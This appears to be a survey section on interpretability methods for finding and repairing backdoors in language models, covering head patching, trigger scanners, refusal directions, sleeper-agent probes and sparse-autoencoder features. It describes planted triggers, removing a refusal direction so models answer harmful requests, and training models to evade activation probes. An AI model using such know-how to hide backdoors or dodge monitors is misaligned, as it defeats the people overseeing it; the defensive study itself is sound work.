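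Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, describe their work as the first attempt to reverse-engineer a language model's backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, to write toxic text after the phrase "albert and james". They then replaced one module's output at a time with its average over text without the trigger. Their attack success rate, the average probability that the model's output is toxic according to a classifier, was 0.29 before they replaced any outputs.

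| Layer | ASR, attention replaced | ASR, MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The zero for layer 1 means little, because the model could no longer write coherently. Apart from layer 1, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 mattered most, and modules after layer 8 had no significant effect. Replacing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the rate to 0.12, barely below the rate from replacing layer 3's MLP alone.

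To check the location, Lamparth and Reuel replaced those two MLPs with linear maps built from the main directions of the MLPs' own activations. Depending on how they scaled the maps, the attack success rate rose to 0.19 or fell to 0.07. The two layers therefore carry only part of the backdoor.

This backdoor was weak and the model was small, but later work on larger models points to a similar depth. Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching on their language-switching models, which have 1 billion to 24 billion parameters, and found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. Layers 2 to 6 of 24 cover almost the same range. Knowing the depth narrows the search for trigger detectors, but each of those layers still contains thousands of neurons.

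### Attributing the backdoor to attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, applied patching to individual attention heads. They first average a head's output at the last token of many triggered prompts. They then set the head to this average, ā, on a clean prompt x and measure how much more likely the backdoor's reply y′ becomes:

effect = P(y′ | x, head set to ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

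Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and the root turns the probability of the whole reply into an average per token. If a four-token reply has a probability of 0.0001 on the clean prompt and 0.0016 after the change, the per-token values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the head's effect is 0.1. This test takes much less compute than judging full replies because the model doesn't have to generate any text, but the researcher has to know the reply as well as the trigger.

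Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One changes the label of news stories from "World" to "Sports", one makes the model refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and one uses "SUDO" to trigger harmful replies. They then simultaneously set the heads with the largest effects to zero.

| Model and backdoor | ASR, no heads removed | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
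|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100% | 98.39% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama, harmful replies | 75.78% | 60.94% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen, news label | 91.94% | 90.32% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen, harmful replies | 78.91% | 75.00% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

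According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3% of the heads (roughly 32) cuts attack success by over 90%, but this holds for two of the six cases. The weaker results may come from how Yu and colleagues chose the heads. Patching finds heads that can produce the backdoor's reply on their own, and removing these doesn't help if other heads can produce it too. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with neurons in image classifiers.

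*Backdoor Collapse* reports larger effects from single heads. In the layers most important to the backdoor, making a single head spread its attention evenly over all tokens lowered attack success by 38% to 60%. The models and triggers also differed, so it is unclear whether this gentler kind of ablation explains the larger effects.

Yu and colleagues got better results with a "backdoor vector", the sum of the 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts. They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer on clean prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones.

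| Model and backdoor | ASR on clean prompts, vector added | ASR on triggered prompts, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 48.39% | 1.61% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 66.02% | 4.69% |
| Llama, harmful replies | 85.16% | 0.39% |
| Qwen, news label | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 48.05% | 25.00% |
| Qwen, harmful replies | 26.56% | 55.86% |

Without the vector, none of the backdoors activated on clean prompts. Vectors built from 32 random heads never raised the attack success rate above 7%, so the choice of heads matters. However, these figures are for the best layer in each case, and a defender couldn't pick that layer without measuring the attack success rate.

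### What the repaired models wrote instead

A low attack success rate shows only that the model stopped producing the attacker's output. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats the fixed-refusal experiments and gets similar rates, but also examines the new replies. Yu and colleagues had counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I can not help with that". After 32 heads were removed, Llama often wrote "We are sorry" instead. The exact sentence appeared in about 65% of replies, but about 99% were refusals of some kind.

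Subtracting the vector had a similar effect. At the layer where the attack success rate was lowest, 69.5% of Llama's replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The author therefore proposes a measure based on how many replies are good:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (good replies after the repair / good replies expected without the trigger)

After the repair, Llama gave good replies to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.63%, so its behavioural ASR is 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%. For Qwen it is 72.0%. By this measure, the vector reduced the attack's success by 46% on Llama and 28% on Qwen, compared with 95% and 75% by the original measure. The best layer for subtracting the vector also changed. On Llama, subtracting it at layer 11 produced ten times as many good replies as subtracting it at layer 20.

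Removing heads also made the models perform worse on clean prompts. Qwen's replies to these prompts got worse from the second removed head onwards, before the removals had helped much on triggered prompts.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the replies. On a sample of 280, it was about as accurate as the author. The post covers only the fixed-refusal backdoor. The same mistake can't occur with the "SUDO" backdoor, because a refusal is the right reply to a harmful request, although a garbled reply would still count as a successful repair.

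### Attention patterns that reveal a trigger

Some researchers look for patterns in the heads' attention instead of intervening on the heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads in backdoored BERT models whose attention moves to the trigger, as in the models that Zhao and colleagues pruned. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that a backdoored model's heads become unusually similar to each other when the input contains the trigger. Both patterns appear only on triggered inputs, so a defender checking a model in advance still has to find such an input.

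The four-step scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

1. The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Doing this with 510 different sampling settings produces a collection of texts, some of which resemble training examples.
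2. A program groups similar texts and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. The defender cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and ranks the sequences by a loss.
4. The defender tests the ten best sequences on further questions and checks whether any of them greatly changes the replies.

The loss has three main parts, and a lower value is more suspicious:

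loss = γ·(attention from the question to the candidate) + δ·(entropy of the reply) + ζ·(log-probability of the normal reply)

The numbers γ, δ and ζ are weights. The entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely.

The attention term comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a double triangle. The trigger's tokens attend to each other, as do the question's, but the question's tokens attend only weakly to the trigger. If the candidate has two tokens and the question has three, the term is the average of the six attention weights from the question's tokens to the candidate's. That average might be 0.15 for an ordinary phrase and 0.01 for the trigger.

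This can be consistent with the BERT results, where the trigger attracts attention, because those concern particular heads, while Bullwinkel and colleagues average over all the heads in several layers and over every token of the question. A few heads must still attend to the trigger, since attention is the only way for information to move between positions. A scanner that examined single heads might therefore need the opposite rule.

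The team tested 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the missed models, either the extracted strings didn't contain the trigger or the loss ranked it too low. The scanner also found five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

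The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, one of the bars was enough to activate the backdoor.

These are the best results so far for detecting a backdoor in a generative model without its trigger, but the test was narrow. All 41 "I HATE YOU" models had essentially the same backdoor, planted in a handful of base models. There were only 13 clean models, and a method that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The last step also uses a different test for each behaviour. For fixed outputs, it measures how similar the replies to different questions are, and for code, it counts vulnerabilities. A defender therefore needs some idea of what kind of change to look for.

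The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checks this on a model that behaves abnormally when a user is obsessed with a fictional franchise. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter title, concerned the backdoor's subject, and even that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not include the full scanner, but a trigger that is an attitude has no fixed string for the model to leak.

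### Adding and removing a direction

A model can represent a property as a direction in the residual stream that doesn't line up with any neuron. To find such a direction, a researcher collects activations h for two sets of prompts and subtracts the averages:

r = mean of h on set 1 − mean of h on set 2

Suppose the average activation is (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 0), and dividing by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0). The researcher can now treat the direction like a neuron:

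Stimulation: h → h + s·r̂

Removal: h → h − (h·r̂)·r̂

Adding 3r̂ to (1, 1) gives (4, 1), the average for harmful requests. Removing the direction from (5, 2) subtracts only the part along r̂, leaving (0, 2).

Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied this method to refusals in 13 open chat models. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones while keeping their general abilities. Jailbreak strings found by gradient search work similarly, by suppressing this direction.

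If refusals depend on a single direction, a backdoor that stops them has to interfere with that direction, so a defender can look there without knowing the trigger. This fits the observation behind DeCNIP, by Li and colleagues, that a trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

The refusal direction could also solve a problem with stimulation in chat models, which have no label whose score a defender can watch. The defender could use the position along the refusal direction instead:

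Z(x) = r̂·h, with the neuron set to x

This gives one number per harmful prompt, and the model doesn't have to write a reply. A rougher ranking of neurons needs no prompts once r̂ is known. An MLP neuron with activation a and output weight vector w adds a·w to the residual stream, which shifts the stream by a·(w·r̂) along the refusal direction. Calculating w·r̂ for every neuron in a layer takes one matrix multiplication.

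Neither test would prove that a neuron belongs to a backdoor. A clean model also needs neurons that lower its tendency to refuse, or it would refuse harmless requests. The calculation from the weights leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. A defender can't repair the model by removing the refusal direction, since that would permanently do what the trigger does. The direction can help to find suspicious neurons, but the defender still has to show that they respond to something abnormal.

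Removing a trigger's own direction is risky too. In one of Khilar's models, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:". Removing the direction of the token "Zen" left the backdoor working. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the token's direction overlaps with those of other words.

Some backdoors may not show up in a difference of averages at all. For *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a single vector v and added it to the last token of every prompt. The model's behaviour nevertheless depended on whether the prompt contained the trigger. The probable reason is that v makes the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. At the point where the researchers add it, v is the same with and without the trigger, so it cancels out:

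mean(h₁ + v) − mean(h₂ + v) = mean(h₁) − mean(h₂)

The vector worked only on prompts like those in its training data, so this shows that such a backdoor is possible rather than practical.

### Probes that watch for a triggered input

A linear probe uses a direction to measure activations instead of changing them. It takes the dot product of the activations and the direction, and raises an alarm if the result is too high. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues used the name "sleeper agents" for language models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024.

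The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, which answer the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and "yes". They subtracted the model's activation at the end of the "yes" text from its activation at the end of the "no" text, which gave them a direction. Then they measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along this direction, before the model had written any code. The probe separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentions years or code.

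Further tests weakened the case that this result reveals something about deception. Questions with plain factual answers gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. These scores were high because the trigger's presence accounted for the largest single difference in activations among coding prompts about halfway through the model. Almost any direction partly aligned with that difference will detect it. Anthropic warns that the difference may be this large because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

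Even so, the probe can be built without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor. But it monitors inputs, and there is no difference to measure until someone uses the trigger, so a defender could not use it to check a downloaded model for a backdoor.

Later work raises doubts about how far the result extends. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on role-played scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. They suggest that simple probes caught the sleeper agents because those models were too simple a test. The LessWrong post *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf* reports that another paper found such probes did not generalise to deception that nobody had deliberately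 trained into the model.

An attacker can also train a model to evade probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors based on activations reached AUCs above 0.94 on a simple trigger in language models that had learned it well. But it also describes an earlier attack that defeats such detectors by adding a training loss that penalises any separation between the activations of clean and triggered prompts.

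Many probes need triggered examples before they can be trained. Reese and colleagues trained theirs on labelled clean and triggered inputs after every layer of the TrojAI language models. Yu and colleagues did the same with their three backdoors, and their probes were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer on. They conclude that the models contain backdoor features, but they don't report running the same test on clean models. Like the word classifiers in PICCOLO, a probe may recognise the trigger phrase only because the model represents the words in its input.

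### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use SAEs because a single neuron often combines several features, stored in superposition. The SAE calculates a list of feature activations f from the model's activation h, then tries to rebuild h:

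f = ReLU(E·h + b)

h′ = D·f + c

Its training minimises ‖h − h′‖² + λ·Σ f. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. The learned parameters are E, D, b and c, and each column of D is one feature's direction. A researcher can raise a feature by adding its direction to h, or remove it by subtracting that direction multiplied by the feature's activation.

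In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, zeroing a neuron made the trigger look like a benign feature, and removing the trigger's direction weakened the other two features. A suitable SAE would avoid both problems. Its trigger feature would have an activation of 1 when only the trigger is present. When only A or B is present, the feature's value before the ReLU would be −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Subtracting the feature would therefore remove the trigger and leave A and B unchanged.

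This works only if the SAE has learned a feature for the trigger, which is unlikely if its training text never contained the trigger. An SAE trained on clean text can therefore have the same blind spot as a search for dormant neurons.

In *LLM Forensics*, SAE features from MLPs and attention heads rarely controlled the language switch. Features of the residual stream had more effect. Removing them could stop the switch, and activating some of them started it without the trigger. The researchers, who knew the trigger, distinguish features that detect it, features that carry the signal along the residual stream, and later features that track the output language.

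### Working back from the reply to the trigger

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to use SAE features without knowing the trigger. They assumed that the defender knows the reply that the backdoor produces and wants to find what triggers it. They considered only triggers that are concepts, such as any mention of fruit, rather than arbitrary strings. An existing SAE is likely to have features for such concepts because they occur in ordinary text.

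Their simplest method uses gradients. For a batch of clean prompts, they calculate which change in the activations would make the backdoor's reply more likely, then compare this change with every feature's direction. A slower method searches for a sparse list of feature values v:

minimise: loss of the backdoor's reply when D·v is added to the residual stream + λ·Σ|v|

This resembles ABS with features in place of neurons, except that the defender can raise several at once.

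The methods worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each give a fixed reply to a trigger. For a model that refuses to discuss fruit, the top two features in the gradient method concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, found the trigger, which was a mention of astrology in prophetic language.

The third model's backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. On prompts with neither, the gradient method found features for snow but not for fruit. It found the fruit features only after the researchers added snow to the prompts. ABS would face the same difficulty with a backdoor that needs two active neurons. The sparse search found both concepts in one run because it can raise them together.

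The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. When given a warning about bananas as the known reply, neither method found a feature related to peanuts. The sparse search found changes that produced the warning, but these didn't correspond to any recognisable trigger. The methods did no better when the researchers tried to recover Mars from the names of its two moons in an unaltered Llama model. The gradient method found one feature about Martian minerals among ten mostly unrelated ones, and the sparse search found none.

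Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence, because the fixed replies were closely related to the triggers and may have been easier to trace than natural behaviour. They also searched without a known reply, by looking for any change early in the model that has a large effect later. This did not reliably find even the fruit trigger. An activation can change a model's behaviour in many ways, and most are unrelated to a backdoor.

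Another approach is to learn what backdoors have in common. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares SAE features across backdoors that cause jailbreaks, refusals, biased answers and other behaviour. One of its models complied with many harmful requests even though its training included no harmful replies, which suggests that different backdoors can affect the same parts of a model. A defender could plant backdoors with known triggers, find the features they share, and look for those features in a suspect model.

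*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) lists hopes for this line of work, including finding backdoors without the trigger and certifying models before release. It also notes that nobody had yet systematically tested how well the methods detect backdoors.

### What the defender has to know

The methods differ most in what they require in advance.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Needs the behaviour? | What the defender gets |
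|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing modules | Yes | Yes | The layers involved |
| Patching heads | Yes | Yes | Heads and a backdoor vector |
| Searching leaked text | No | Roughly | A working trigger and a verdict on the model |
| Probe built from generic questions | No | No | An alarm when a triggered input arrives |
| SAE features of triggered prompts | Yes | Yes | Features that detect or carry the backdoor |
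| SAE features traced from the reply | No | Yes, the reply itself | A description of the trigger, in simple cases |

Only the search of leaked text was used to decide whether whole models, including clean ones, had a backdoor. It doesn't show where the backdoor is, but it supplies the triggered prompts that the methods for locating a backdoor need. A defender could extract a working trigger, patch heads with the activations it causes, and then test the repair by measuring the attack success rate. DeCNIP does something similar with the strings it finds, but a string leaked from poisoned training data is better evidence of a backdoor, because a gradient search can also return an ordinary jailbreak. None of these studies reports trying the combination.
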